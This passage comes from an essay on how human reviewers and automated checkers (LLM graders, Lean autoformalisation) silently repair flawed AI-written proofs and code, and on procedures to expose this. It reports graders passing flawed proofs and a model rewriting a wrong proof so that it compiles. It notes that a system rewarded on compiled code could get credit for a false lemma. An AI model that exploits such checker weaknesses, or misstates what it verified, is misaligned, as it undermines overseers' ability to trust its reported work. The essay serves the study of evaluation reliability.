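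Researchers could take some of the test material from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which has five groups of questions with long solutions. Four groups cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth mixes law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Experts marked the solutions as correct or flawed, and in most cases identified the errors. The mathematics set has 190 solutions, half of them flawed, and the programming set has almost 1,300 items.

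The labels let researchers test whether a judge can find the actual error as well as give the right verdict. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, both now old models, were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was worse at identifying what was wrong.

Each item in the programming set contains a program and an argument about whether the program is correct. Some arguments reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which makes them especially relevant to silent repair. Human experts identified the problem with such arguments only 26% of the time, and the best model did so 40%. On the wider set of flawed arguments, the figures were 60% and 77%.

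When an argument reaches the right verdict, people may supply better reasons than it gives, or they may read it less carefully. The scores can't separate these explanations. They may also understate how many flaws people noticed, because a judge got credit only for naming the same problem as the expert who labelled the item, and experts often disagreed.

*FindTheFlaws* mostly contains errors serious enough to produce a wrong final answer. To study silent repair, researchers would need more flawed solutions with correct answers, and would need to write a matching version of each with a fatal flaw. They could start with the roughly 300 programming arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

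## Procedures that make reviewers state their assumptions

Developers can't build matched pairs of flawed proofs for every review, but they can ask reviewers to say aloud or write down what they would otherwise add in their heads. Most procedures for this come from mathematics and software engineering, and are older than the AI systems whose work they might help check. They don't all guard against the same mistake, and some could make silent repair more common if reviewers keep their additions to themselves.

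### Working on the problem first

A reviewer can solve the problem, or at least commit to an answer, before seeing the author's work. This mainly guards against deference, which Ziadeh and Knoche's survey suggests is stronger when people see a system's recommendation first.

People can still abandon an answer after committing to it. In both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, participants gave a probability before they saw the model's answer, and on average they still ended up more confident in it. Everyone committed first, so we can't tell whether they would have deferred even more without doing so. They also knew too little about the topics to defend their first answers.

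A reviewer who has solved the whole problem is in a stronger position because they know where the difficulty lies. Abouzaid had proved the result in Problem 8 himself, so he knew where to look for the gap in the models' attempts. But a reviewer who knows the correct version of each step may read it into the author's text, or may not read the author's version at all, like the older referees whom one of Greiffenhagen's editors described. To avoid this, a reviewer could compare the two solutions step by step and mark every step that appears only in their own.

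Programmers can commit to something much smaller, such as a prediction of what a function will return. Running the function then reveals any silent repair that changed their prediction, as with `page_count`. When programmers predicted the exact output of ten small Python programs, experience usually helped, but it could hurt a great deal when a program broke a common assumption about how its lines are related. Those who got it wrong may have silently repaired the program by reading it as they expected it to be, though some may just have read carelessly.

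For a proof, which has no output to predict, the reviewer can write down a few cases the claim should cover. A reviewer who lists the solutions of x² = x before reading the proof of Claim B will have 0 on the list and reject the claim. Small predictions like these take minutes, while solving a research problem independently could take far longer than an ordinary review.

### Paraphrasing each step aloud

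Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes a review procedure that IBM used in the 1970s. About four people first study a program's design or code alone. They then meet, and one of them, the reader, paraphrases it aloud while the others ask questions. The reader must cover every piece of logic and follow every branch at least once.

In Fagan's inspection method, when the group recognises an error, a moderator records it and the reader moves on. The group may note an obvious solution but must not search for one, because Fagan thought teams worked best with one objective at a time. The author corrects the errors later, and the moderator checks that every recorded error has been dealt with. This makes every repair visible, provided somebody notices the flaw.

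Covering every branch guards against misses. Paraphrasing can also expose a silent repair, because other people hear the reader's version while looking at the original code. Someone who has mentally corrected `page_count` might say "this divides and rounds up", and a colleague who sees `//` can object. The paraphrase has to describe what the code does, because a description of its purpose, such as "this works out how many pages we need", gives the colleague nothing to object to.

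In later testing, code that had been through IBM's inspections had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in less formal "walk-throughs". At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a program of about 4,400 statements caught 82% of all the errors found by the end of its first six months in use. Most of the logic errors were omissions from the design, the kind of gap a knowledgeable reader might fill in.

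These figures don't show how much the paraphrasing helped. Fagan was describing IBM's own method, and the teams also prepared in advance, used checklists and had several people looking for errors. A written form of paraphrasing did less well in an experiment with students who reviewed Java code. Some of them wrote a short description of what each part of the program did before comparing it with the specification. They took longer than students who read the code however they liked, and didn't find significantly more bugs on average. However, between them they found every bug, including some that nobody in the other group found.

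Fagan estimated that a four-person inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours, although this saved time overall because errors took much less work to fix early. The meeting may not be the most useful part. In *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, Johnson and Tjahjono (1998) compared reviews with and without meetings in an experiment with 24 groups of three. The meetings took significantly more effort and did not uncover significantly more defects, but they did reduce the number of false alarms. Reviewers might therefore save time by writing their paraphrases alone and meeting only to settle disputed points.

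### Explaining each step to oneself

A reader can also explain, at each line of a proof, how it follows from earlier lines or from something they already know. A short Loughborough University booklet teaches students to do this and distinguishes these explanations from less effective comments, such as rewording the line or remarking that it makes sense.

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, tested the training on 76 mathematics undergraduates. Half spent about twenty minutes on it, while the rest read about the history of right-angled triangles. All then studied a proof about prime numbers and commented on it line by line.

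The trained students gave an average of 6.0 explanations that used a definition, theorem or idea not written in the proof, compared with 3.2 for the others. They also scored higher on a test of their understanding of the proof (18.2 out of 28, compared with 14.2).

In a second experiment, Hodds and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 28 students. Those who had done the training moved their eyes between lines more often, as if checking how the lines were connected, and did not take significantly longer to read the proof. The researchers then tried a 15-minute version in an ordinary lecture. The improvement was smaller but still present 20 days later.

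Explaining each line should make it harder to skim past a step or accept it on trust. It might not reduce silent repair, though, because the trained students supplied nearly twice as many unstated reasons as the others. Supplying reasons helps a reader understand a sound proof, but a reader determined to explain every line of a flawed one may come up with a reason the author never had. The students in these experiments were trying to understand proofs, not find errors in them, so the results don't show which effect would be larger when reviewing.

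Reviewers could avoid this problem by recording the source of each reason. "This holds because x is positive, as the claim says" and "this holds because x is presumably not 0" both explain a step, but only the first is grounds for approving it. The training takes little time, though experienced mathematicians may gain less from it because they already move between the lines of a proof more than students do.

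### Making the author give the reasons

Reviewers have less to fill in if authors must give a reason for every step. Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, recommends breaking a proof into numbered steps and naming the facts that justify each one. If a reason is complicated, the author breaks it into smaller steps underneath. The last step must prove the original statement.

Lamport demonstrates this on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem is that a function is increasing on an interval if its slope is positive everywhere on that interval. Spivak begins by choosing two points in the interval, a and b, with a < b. When Lamport made this the first numbered step, he could not justify it, because Spivak's definition allows an interval with only one point.

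The theorem is still true. A function is increasing if its value is higher at b than at a for every such pair of points, and an interval with one point has no pairs to check. But Spivak doesn't explain this. He ends his proof by showing that the function is higher at b, and the reader has to work out why that proves the theorem. In Lamport's format the proof can't end there, because the last step has to be the theorem itself.

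The proof also uses the mean value theorem, by which the slope at some point between a and b equals the average slope between them. In his first structured version, Lamport cited this theorem without mentioning that it applies only to continuous functions. He noticed the omission by imagining a curious child who asks "why?" after every statement. The theorem applies here because the function has a slope at every point, and any such function is continuous by another theorem, 36 pages earlier in the book.

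A mathematician could fill in all these omissions, so they are acceptable for an expert reader. But Lamport had to work through a very familiar proof twice to find them all. The structured version took up about 40% more space, even before he added the last details.

The evidence that this format reveals errors is anecdotal. Lamport recalls rediscovering an error in a well-known topology textbook only by writing a structured version of the proof. Another mathematician tried to find the same error this way and failed. When Lamport asked to see the attempt, the mathematician started typing it up and, after hours of work in all, found what seemed to be the error. The mathematician may have needed to make the argument clear to somebody else, not just write it out.

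*Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested a different format, proposed by Uri Leron, that begins with a summary of the whole argument and puts the details in separate levels below. In the study, 300 mathematics students read a proof in either this format or the usual one. For one of the two proofs, 76% of the students who read the structured version could identify a good summary, compared with 63% of those who read the usual version. But the structured versions didn't help students explain why particular steps held. In interviews, five of six students complained that structured proofs jumped around.

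This is only indirect evidence about Lamport's format, which keeps each reason next to its step. Fuller and colleagues also tested understanding, not error detection. A result from secondary school students reading geometry proofs is more encouraging. They were better at finding and correcting mistakes when the proof grouped information by parts of the diagram than when it used the usual two columns of statements and reasons. Since the usual layout already gives a reason for each statement, the benefit must have come from how the layout organised the information.

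Requiring reasons would address the complaint that AI-written proofs explain easy steps at length and gloss over hard ones. If the only reason given for the hardest step is "standard arguments", a reviewer can see at once that something is missing. But an author can also give a false reason. OpenAI's attempt at Problem 2 already named a "familiar construction" for a function that can't exist, so requiring reasons would not have stopped a reviewer from deferring to that claim.

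People have been slow to adopt structured proofs. One referee told Lamport that a long one was "very tedious" and did not separate trivial steps from surprising ones, although another found the format very helpful. In a note about *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport recalls that mathematicians who heard the ideas in a talk were open to them but not ready to try them. Reluctance to write structured proofs matters less when an AI system writes them, but someone still has to read them.

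### Checklists and training

A checklist tells reviewers which kinds of flaw to look for, so it mainly helps them avoid overlooking flaws. IBM's inspection teams based their checklists on the errors that recent inspections had found most often. In an extract that Fagan printed from a design checklist, 14 of the 19 questions were about things that might be missing.

The wording of such questions matters. A reviewer who read "divide by x" and silently assumed that x is not 0 will answer yes to "Is x different from 0?" If the question is instead "Where does the author show that x is not 0?", the reviewer has to reread the text, because they can answer only by pointing to a line.

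Results for checklists are mixed. Braz and colleagues found that telling reviewers to look for security flaws helped a lot, but adding a checklist made no significant difference. In another experiment, students reviewing Java code did better with a checklist than when they wrote descriptions of the code or traced how it would handle typical uses. A checklist may help mainly by telling people what to look for.

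Training has had modest effects too. Short courses made little difference to the medical reviewers Schroter and colleagues tested. Hodds and colleagues had better results from teaching a single reading habit, but they measured understanding immediately after the training or within three weeks, so the two findings don't conflict.

Checklists and short courses cost little. Their main weakness is that they cover only the flaws somebody has thought of, and AI systems may make other mistakes.

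### Reporting what the reviewer accepted

A reviewer who trusts part of an argument can say so. Sienicki and Sienicki sort the findings in reviews of OpenAI's ten results into four categories:

- a confirmed mathematical error
- an unresolved gap, where a necessary step lacks enough justification
- an expository omission, which a reader can fill in without changing the claim
- "verification incomplete", where the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge.

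The last category gives reviewers an alternative to approving or objecting when they haven't done enough work for either. It guards against deference by letting later readers see which parts still depend on trust. For example, an early reviewer of Problem 2 could have written "I accepted the construction of V without checking it". The next reader would then have known to check that step, which was probably the fatal flaw.

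Sienicki and Sienicki also recommend that each report begin with details such as the exact version of the manuscript, the reviewer's expertise, any help from AI, and any unresolved dependencies. These details take little effort to record and could make problems like the missing overbar easier to trace. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how to use such reports but do not test whether the reports lead reviewers to find more errors.

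This kind of report can't expose a silent repair by itself, because a reviewer who unknowingly corrected a step will sincerely say they checked it.

### The assumption list

An assumption list asks for more detail. The reviewer goes through the work and asks what makes each step follow. If the reason is on the page, there is nothing to record. If the reviewer had to supply it, they add an entry with four parts:

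1. the step, quoted word for word
2. the premise they supplied
3. where that premise comes from
4. whether the work fails without it.

Copying the step exactly gives the reviewer another chance to see what it says, and lets someone else compare the quotation with the original. Omitting a premise is acceptable if it has a source, such as a condition in the claim, an earlier line or a standard result. If the reviewer can't find a source, the step has a gap or is false. The fourth part separates premises that the work needs from background that only made it easier to follow.

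The reviewer then gives separate scores to the work as written and the repaired version. Developers who want to train or assess the author should use the first score, and readers who want to know whether the result can be salvaged should use the second.

#### A proof with two omissions

One of the proofs in Davies and colleagues' experiment on authorship makes a good example. The claim is that if n² + 1 is a prime number greater than 5, then the whole number n ends in 0, 4 or 6. A shortened version of the proof runs as follows:

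1. Suppose n² + 1 is prime and greater than 5.
2. Then n has the form 10k, 10k + 2, 10k + 4, 10k + 6 or 10k + 8.
3. Squaring these and adding 1 gives numbers ending in 1, 5, 7, 7 and 5.
4. So n ends in 0, 4 or 6.

The full proof includes the calculations for step 3. For instance, (10k + 2)² + 1 equals 10(10k² + 4k) + 5, which ends in 5. Steps 2 and 4 each need something that the shortened version leaves out.

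| Step as written | Premise supplied | Where it comes from | Does the proof fail without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Then n has the form 10k, 10k + 2, 10k + 4, 10k + 6 or 10k + 8." | n is even. | A prime greater than 5 is odd, so n² is even. Odd numbers have odd squares, so n is even too. | Yes, because n could end in an odd digit. |
| "So n ends in 0, 4 or 6." | n² + 1 does not end in 5. | A number ending in 5 is a multiple of 5, and a multiple of 5 greater than 5 is not prime. | Yes, because n could end in 2 or 8. |

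The proof omits two premises it needs, but each follows from the claim's conditions by routine reasoning. The omissions are therefore acceptable for a reader who knows basic number theory, and the reviewer approves the proof.

Now suppose that the author leaves out "greater than 5" in both the claim and the first step. A reader might supply almost the same premises from habit, thinking that primes are odd and that multiples of 5 aren't prime. But the first premise fails for 2, and the second fails for 5. These primes are the values of n² + 1 when n is 1 and 2. Neither 1 nor 2 ends in 0, 4 or 6, so the new claim is false.

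The list gives the reviewer a good chance of noticing this. To fill in the third column, they have to say why n² + 1 is odd, and "because it is prime" is not enough without a condition that excludes 2.

| Claim | Work as written | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5 | Pass | Pass, with two routine additions |
| n² + 1 is a prime | Fail | Pass, after adding "greater than 5" to the claim |

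The two proofs are the same once repaired. A reviewer who gave each proof only one score, based on its repaired version, would give both authors full credit.

The scores also depend on the marking scheme. Shao and colleagues' scheme gives 0.5 to a sound proof with omitted details, so the first proof might receive 0.5 as written and 1 after repair. A scheme meant for experts might give it 1 both times. Before they start, reviewers need to know which omissions lower the score, or their scores will reflect their different standards as well as the quality of the work.

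#### Code and data

The same list works for programs. For `page_count`, the reviewer would quote `return total // size` and ask when this gives the right number of pages. It does only if the total is a multiple of the page size. Nothing in the program guarantees that, so the function fails as written.

For the blood pressure analysis, the premise is that no zeros went into the average. The reviewer would have to look in the code or the data for the source of this premise.

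### Assumptions that reviewers don't notice

The most serious objection to an assumption list is that reviewers can't write down an assumption they don't know they made. For example, a reviewer who misreads "rounds down" as "rounds up" may think the reason for the step is already on the page and leave the assumption off the list.

The evidence suggests that people can become aware of some of these assumptions. After about twenty minutes of training, students in Hodds and colleagues' study mentioned nearly twice as many reasons that were not in the proof. Lamport found the missing continuity condition by questioning a step that had already seemed justified. In both cases, people went back to each line and asked why it held. Reviewers who try to recall their assumptions after they finish reading would probably do worse, because a step that caused them no trouble is easy to forget.

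A list will still miss some repairs. For important work, the reviewer could give a reason for every step and mark whether that reason came from the text. A second person could then check the reasons marked as coming from the text. The restatement test could catch other repairs, since it doesn't rely on the reviewer knowing they changed anything.

### Lists that become routine

Reviewers who must complete a list for every proof may start writing "standard result" beside each step without thinking. A form can also make a careless review look thorough.

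Braz's results are a reason to take this seriously, since they show that a well-designed checklist can add little even on first use. But an assumption list is harder to complete mechanically than a list of yes-or-no questions, because each entry must quote a specific step and give the source of a premise. It is also easier to check. Anyone who reviews the shortened proof about n² + 1 should list the premise that n is even, so a blank list shows that they either overlooked it or thought it too trivial to record.

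Developers could monitor reviewers by occasionally giving them a proof with known omissions, some of them serious, and counting how many appear on each reviewer's list. If the count falls over several months, reviewers are probably filling in the lists out of habit.

### Trivial complaints

A reviewer who must record every missing reason could fill pages with facts that no reader needs. The referee who found Lamport's long proof tedious similarly complained that it gave trivial steps as much prominence as important ones. Such lists could also lower the scores of good work if developers count the entries.

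The list should therefore record omissions without treating them as faults. Both entries for the proof about n² + 1 are necessary premises, and neither counts against the author under a scheme meant for experts. The reviewer can leave out facts that every intended reader uses constantly, such as the rules of arithmetic, as long as the instructions permit this in advance. When reviewers disagree about whether an entry matters, a short meeting could help. Johnson and Tjahjono's groups used meetings to remove false alarms, though they found no more real defects that way.

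The time lists take is a harder problem, because a long proof may contain hundreds of steps. But developers can estimate how much silent repair, misses and deference inflate an approval rate without a list for every proof. In the small model, about 15% of the approved proofs were flawed. If lists exposed every flaw, using them on 100 randomly chosen approved proofs would usually estimate this share to within about 7 percentage points. In practice, lists would miss some flaws, so the estimate would be a minimum.

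### Combining the procedures

These procedures could work well together because they guard against different mistakes. A reviewer might first write down a few predictions, then complete an assumption list while reading, and finally report what they accepted on trust. The predictions give them something to compare with the author's answer, and the list makes them look for reasons in the text.

None of the trials described here tested that combination on AI-written work, or whether reviewers catch more flaws when an AI system writes a structured proof and a person lists the premises that are still missing. Reviewers might find such a proof easier to check, or might trust it more because every step comes with a reason.

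A fair trial of these procedures would need to account for the extra time they take. One group of reviewers could follow the combined procedure while another spent the same time reading in their usual way. Both groups would be warned that some of the proofs might be flawed. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra time or the warning. If both groups reviewed the matched fixable and fatal proofs described earlier, the researchers could also see whether the procedure reduced silent repair or only made reviewers stricter about everything.

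## Automated checkers that repair what they check

Expert review is too slow for training. Gonzalez and colleagues needed more than 1,000 hours of expert time to mark about 1,300 university-level proofs, and a training run can need a score for every proof the system writes. Developers therefore ask a language model to mark the proofs, or have one translate them into Lean for a computer to check. Researchers call this translation *autoformalisation*.

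Checking work with a language model or with Lean can end up judging a corrected version of it. A language model's training data includes the standard version of most arguments, so the model may supply a missing step as readily as an expert would. Lean itself supplies nothing, but the model that writes the Lean code can correct the argument along the way, and Lean then checks the corrected argument. It is hard to tell whether a program notices a repair, so the practical question is whether its output records one.

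### How often graders pass flawed proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues had 48 experts mark the proofs in QEDBench from 0 to 1, and counted 0.9 or more as a pass. Seven language models then marked the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. All three models are now old, and current ones would probably do better on the same proofs.

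The graders also marked the proofs by the stricter scheme, which imitates undergraduate marking.

| Grader, using the stricter scheme | Flawed proofs it passed | Sound proofs it failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

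The stricter scheme made little difference to how many flawed proofs the graders passed. Graders that passed fewer flawed proofs also tended to fail more sound ones, so they may differ partly in general strictness, not just in skill at finding flaws. The last column may overstate the graders' mistakes, because the experts used the more permissive scheme and may have passed some proofs that left out steps the stricter scheme requires.

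The graders were sometimes too strict. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', but in complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis let authors leave standard steps implicit, while the graders penalise this.

### Repair, miss or plain generosity

These rates don't show why a grader passed a flawed proof, but some of the individual cases give clues.

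One task concerned plane graphs, which are points joined by lines that don't cross. The *dual* of a plane graph has a point in each region of the original, including the region outside, and a line joining two of these new points across every original line that separates their regions. The dual has as many regions as the original graph has points only if the original is in one piece. Two separate triangles, for example, have six points, but their dual has five regions.

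All five AI systems that attempted this task left out the condition that the graph is connected, and the human expert gave each of them 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as grader, gave one of the solutions 0.9 and praised its construction. It may have silently repaired the solution by assuming a connected graph, since that is how a reader typically pictures one. But its comments don't mention the condition, so it could equally have missed that the condition was needed.

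In another case, GPT-5.2 Pro identified a fatal flaw in a solution but still gave it half marks (0.5) because it established part of what the task required. The task was to build a function g for which the integral of |g|^p is finite for one chosen power p and infinite for every other power. GPT-5.2 Pro explained that for the solution's function, the integral is also finite for smaller powers, and that the solver's attempted fix could not work.

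The order of the questions may explain this. Gonzalez and colleagues first asked each grader for only a score, then showed it that score and asked for a justification. GPT-5.2 Pro may therefore have found the flaw only when it had to explain a score it could no longer change.

An obvious remedy is to ask the checker to list a proof's errors before marking it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tests this on competition proofs marked out of 7. Listing errors first cut o4-mini's average error against the experts' marks from 1.37 to 1.25 points, but raised the average error of o3, a stronger grader, from 0.96 to 1.07.

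Some of the generous scores can't be the result of repair, because the submissions contained no argument to repair. A few systems in QEDBench ran out of time and submitted only the problem statement and an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of these submissions 0.25 or 0.5, partly for formatting.

### Giving the grader the answer

A grader might do better if it can compare the proof with a correct solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tested this with ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts had marked each solution from 0 to 7. The best grader, ProofGrader, ran o3 five times with an official solution and a marking scheme and took the median mark. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It marked 10.8% of the solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

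ProofGrader sometimes described a false claim as "missing justification". In one case, DeepSeek-R1 attempted a problem from the 2024 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad and claimed that a certain expression is never negative. Simple counterexamples disprove this, and the rest of the solution depends on the claim. Calling the claim's flaw missing justification implies that the claim could be justified, so the grader assumed a repair was possible without attempting one.

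Without a solution or marking scheme, o3 gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. It called one proof "essentially correct" and gave it full marks. When o3 had both documents, it found that a key inequality in that proof fails for some values, and gave the proof 1 point.

An official solution could also encourage repair, because it shows the grader the correct version of each step. The results for six models are mixed. With all six, adding the official solution lowered the average mark by 0.1 to 0.7 points when the grader had no other guidance, but raised it by 0.3 to 0.8 points when the grader already had a marking scheme.

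o3's marks had been too low, and the rise made them almost exactly right on average. The official solution may have helped it recognise real progress. GPT-4o's marks were already a full point too high with the marking scheme alone, and adding the official solution raised the error to 1.8 points. We would expect this if GPT-4o were reading the official solution into the proofs, but the experiment can't show that it was.

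### A wrong proof that became a correct one

Lean removes the problem of generous marking, since it either accepts a proof or doesn't, but somebody has to translate the written proof into Lean first. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two aims for this translation. The usual aim is to prove the theorem. A person sets the theorem's statement in Lean, and the model uses the written proof as a guide to writing code that compiles, meaning that Lean accepts every step. A more demanding aim is to check the written proof, which requires code that also follows the author's argument.

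They show the difference with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, and take the claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a bad proof of it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
2. Both factors are at least 0 when x is at least −1.
3. So p(x) is at least 0.

The first step is false. Multiplying out (x − 1)(x + 1)² gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. The second step is also false, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

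The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square can't be negative, and neither can x + 1 when x is at least −1. So fixing the first step also makes the second one true, and the proof works.

Bastounis and colleagues gave the bad proof to ChatGPT-6 (Astra Ultra) and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who compared the two proofs could see the change, but someone who checked only that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was correct.

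People usually count this task as a success when Lean accepts the code, which encourages such repairs. The model writes code, Lean tests it, and the model revises it until it passes. Code that states the wrong factorisation can never compile, so a model given the bad proof can succeed only by changing the argument rather than translating it faithfully.

A change doesn't always mean the original was wrong. In another test, Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a correct proof about symmetric matrices that began by changing to more convenient coordinates. The model returned a different correct proof that skipped this step.

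Compiled code is still good evidence that the theorem is true, as long as the Lean statement matches the written one. A proof of Claim B, for example, could never compile in Lean because the claim is false. This is why the Logos tool could catch the false claim in Buzzard's exposition. A bad proof of a true theorem is much easier to miss, because the model can replace it with a good one.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

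The same question arises with one of the best-known results of 2026, the proof OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. These equations describe how fluids flow, and for decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down in a finite time. OpenAI released both a written paper and Lean code. The theorem is proved, but there is a dispute over whether the Lean code also confirms the paper's argument.

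Bastounis and colleagues found places where it does not. One is in Lemma 8.6, which uses an operation N that measures how quickly a function changes in a fixed direction. The lemma has to undo N, recovering a function from its rate of change F, and show that the result is not too large. Write ‖F‖ₙ for the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order n. For each whole number m, the two versions are:

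- paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ is at most a constant times ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ is at most a constant times ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of F, so it is a weaker result.

Both proofs break F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, but they start with different numbers of derivatives. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). Undoing N can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by |k|^m, which leaves at most about 1/|k|³. The sum of these terms over all pairs k is finite because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof starts with m + 5 derivatives, so it adds up terms of about 1/|k|⁴.

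By this count, the paper's version looks right too, provided its bound on the effect of undoing N is correct. The Lean code probably didn't repair a mistake here, but it didn't check the paper's bound. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, and make no claim about whether it is correct.

The mismatch casts no doubt on the theorem, but it matters if a developer rewards a system for its written proofs and tests them by whether the Lean code compiles. The system could then earn full credit for a paper that contains a false lemma, as long as the Lean code proves the theorem another way.

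#### Making the translation follow the paper

One way to reduce this risk is to require the code to prove the original argument's intermediate claims as well as its theorem. If the Lean code for the polynomial had to include the line p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², it would fail, and the reader would know where. If the Navier–Stokes code had to prove Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives, a successful compilation would confirm the paper's bound. She and Wang's software for statistics papers takes a similar approach.

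Somebody still has to check that each Lean statement means the same as the written one. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the code back into English does not avoid this, because a model can also make changes on the way back. They argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop and which no program can solve in general. This result rules out a method that works for every possible text, but it doesn't show how often a careful translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

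Checking a statement is also usually quicker than checking its proof, as Buzzard found with the twelve-page counterexample. A paper with a hundred lemmas would take much longer, but a reviewer could start with the lemmas that the main result depends on most.

### Checkers that must keep the author's route

Lean isn't practical for all research mathematics, partly because its libraries don't yet cover every field. So some researchers have tried to get language models to check ordinary written proofs without improving them.

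*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes a checker that writes out each step of a proof in more detail. Like self-explanation, this could encourage repair, so the expanded step has to follow the author's reasoning and end with exactly the same statement. The checker also has to separate what it took from the proof, what it took from outside and what is trivial background. It has to prove any outside result it uses or cite a precise source.

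Each step begins as "open". The checker marks it "verified" when the expansion is complete, or "flawed" when it can point to a definite error, such as a false statement or a misused theorem. It then reconsiders each flawed step in case the objection is only a quibble. The proof passes if every step is verified. A step that the checker can neither complete nor refute stays open, and the proof eventually fails.

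The test used 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged, mostly attempts at First Proof problems. With an ordinary prompt, which asked for an assessment of the whole proof at once, the model caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. The step-by-step checker rejected all 10, but it also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs.

In one of those three, the proof relied on a certain group being *linear*, meaning its elements can be written as matrices. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, but specialists in that area take it for granted, so leaving it unstated was acceptable to them. The checker detected the missing condition and did not add it. A checker that isn't set up to apply that convention can't distinguish such an omission from a real gap, and a more lenient one might have added the condition without establishing whether it was justified.

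The improvement from 8 to 10 is only two proofs, so it gives a rough idea at best of how much the method helps.

#### Pseudo-Formalization

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) borrow some of Lean's structure but keep ordinary mathematical language. A model rewrites the proof as a series of short blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. Another call to the model then checks one block at a time, given only the assumptions and earlier results that the block may use.

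The instructions are meant to prevent repair at every stage. The model that rewrites the proof must not fix it, strengthen it or add reasons. A separate check compares the rewrite with the original and sends it back if the meaning has changed. If the proof uses a term in two senses, the checking model must fail the block instead of choosing the sense that works.

The blocks helped in checking one competition solution, which proved that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but has numbers of both signs. In a long proof, a reader might misremember the earlier result as the stronger one the lemma needs. Here the earlier result appeared beside the lemma, and the checker caught the difference.

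Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary prompt on three sets of proofs:

| Material | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 16 First Proof solutions with 24 known errors, one run | 66%, compared with 54% | Nearly a quarter of objections for both methods |
| 200 AI-written competition solutions, eight runs | About 90% for both methods | 28% fewer with the new method |
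| 100 research papers with 109 known errors, eight runs | Roughly 60% for both, somewhat more with the new method | Fewer with the new method |

In the First Proof test, the gain is about three more errors found. In the test on research papers, some of the "false" alarms may have pointed to real errors, because the researchers knew only about errors that the authors had later corrected.

Barkallah and colleagues did not test the method without the ban on repair, so the ban may not be the reason for the improvement. Removing the check that compares the rewrite with the original made the results only slightly worse. Removing the final stage did much more harm, leaving the method worse than the ordinary prompt. In that stage, a model returns to the original proof, discards objections that are mistaken or that come only from the rewrite, and looks for errors the earlier checks missed.

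So a checker that isn't allowed to repair anything seems to need a second reading by a model that can overrule it. That model might dismiss a real gap as harmless, which would reintroduce silent repair. Its instructions forbid one form of this, which is excusing a gap in the original because the rewrite tried to fill it.

### When a checker should mention a gap

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* is more permissive and tells its checker to ignore gaps that a competent reader could fill. This checker should report nothing on the proof of Claim A, which doesn't say why x is not 0, while a checker that records every missing reason would mention the omission.

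The permissive rule makes sense when experts have little time and must deal with each objection. Suppose 5 of 100 proofs are flawed and the step-by-step checker performs as it did on the 21 proofs. It would stop all 5 flawed proofs and about 26 of the 95 sound ones, so experts would have to read about 31 proofs to find those 5. If they only want to know which theorems to believe, they would spend most of that effort on omissions they could have filled in themselves.

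The stricter rule is better suited to scoring an AI system's proofs for training, since the system may be unable to fill a gap that a competent reader could. False alarms also do less harm here, because the checker can send its question back to the system instead of to an expert. If the system can show that x is not 0, it can add the line in seconds. If it can't, the developer has found a weakness that the permissive checker would have concealed. The checker should request the reason without suggesting one, or the system may copy the checker's repair.

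The permissive rule also has a weakness. To decide that a competent reader could fill a gap, the checker has to fill it, at least roughly, and a model that does this carelessly will pass Claim B as well as Claim A. The rule is safer if the checker has to attempt the repair in writing, as SnapJudge does.

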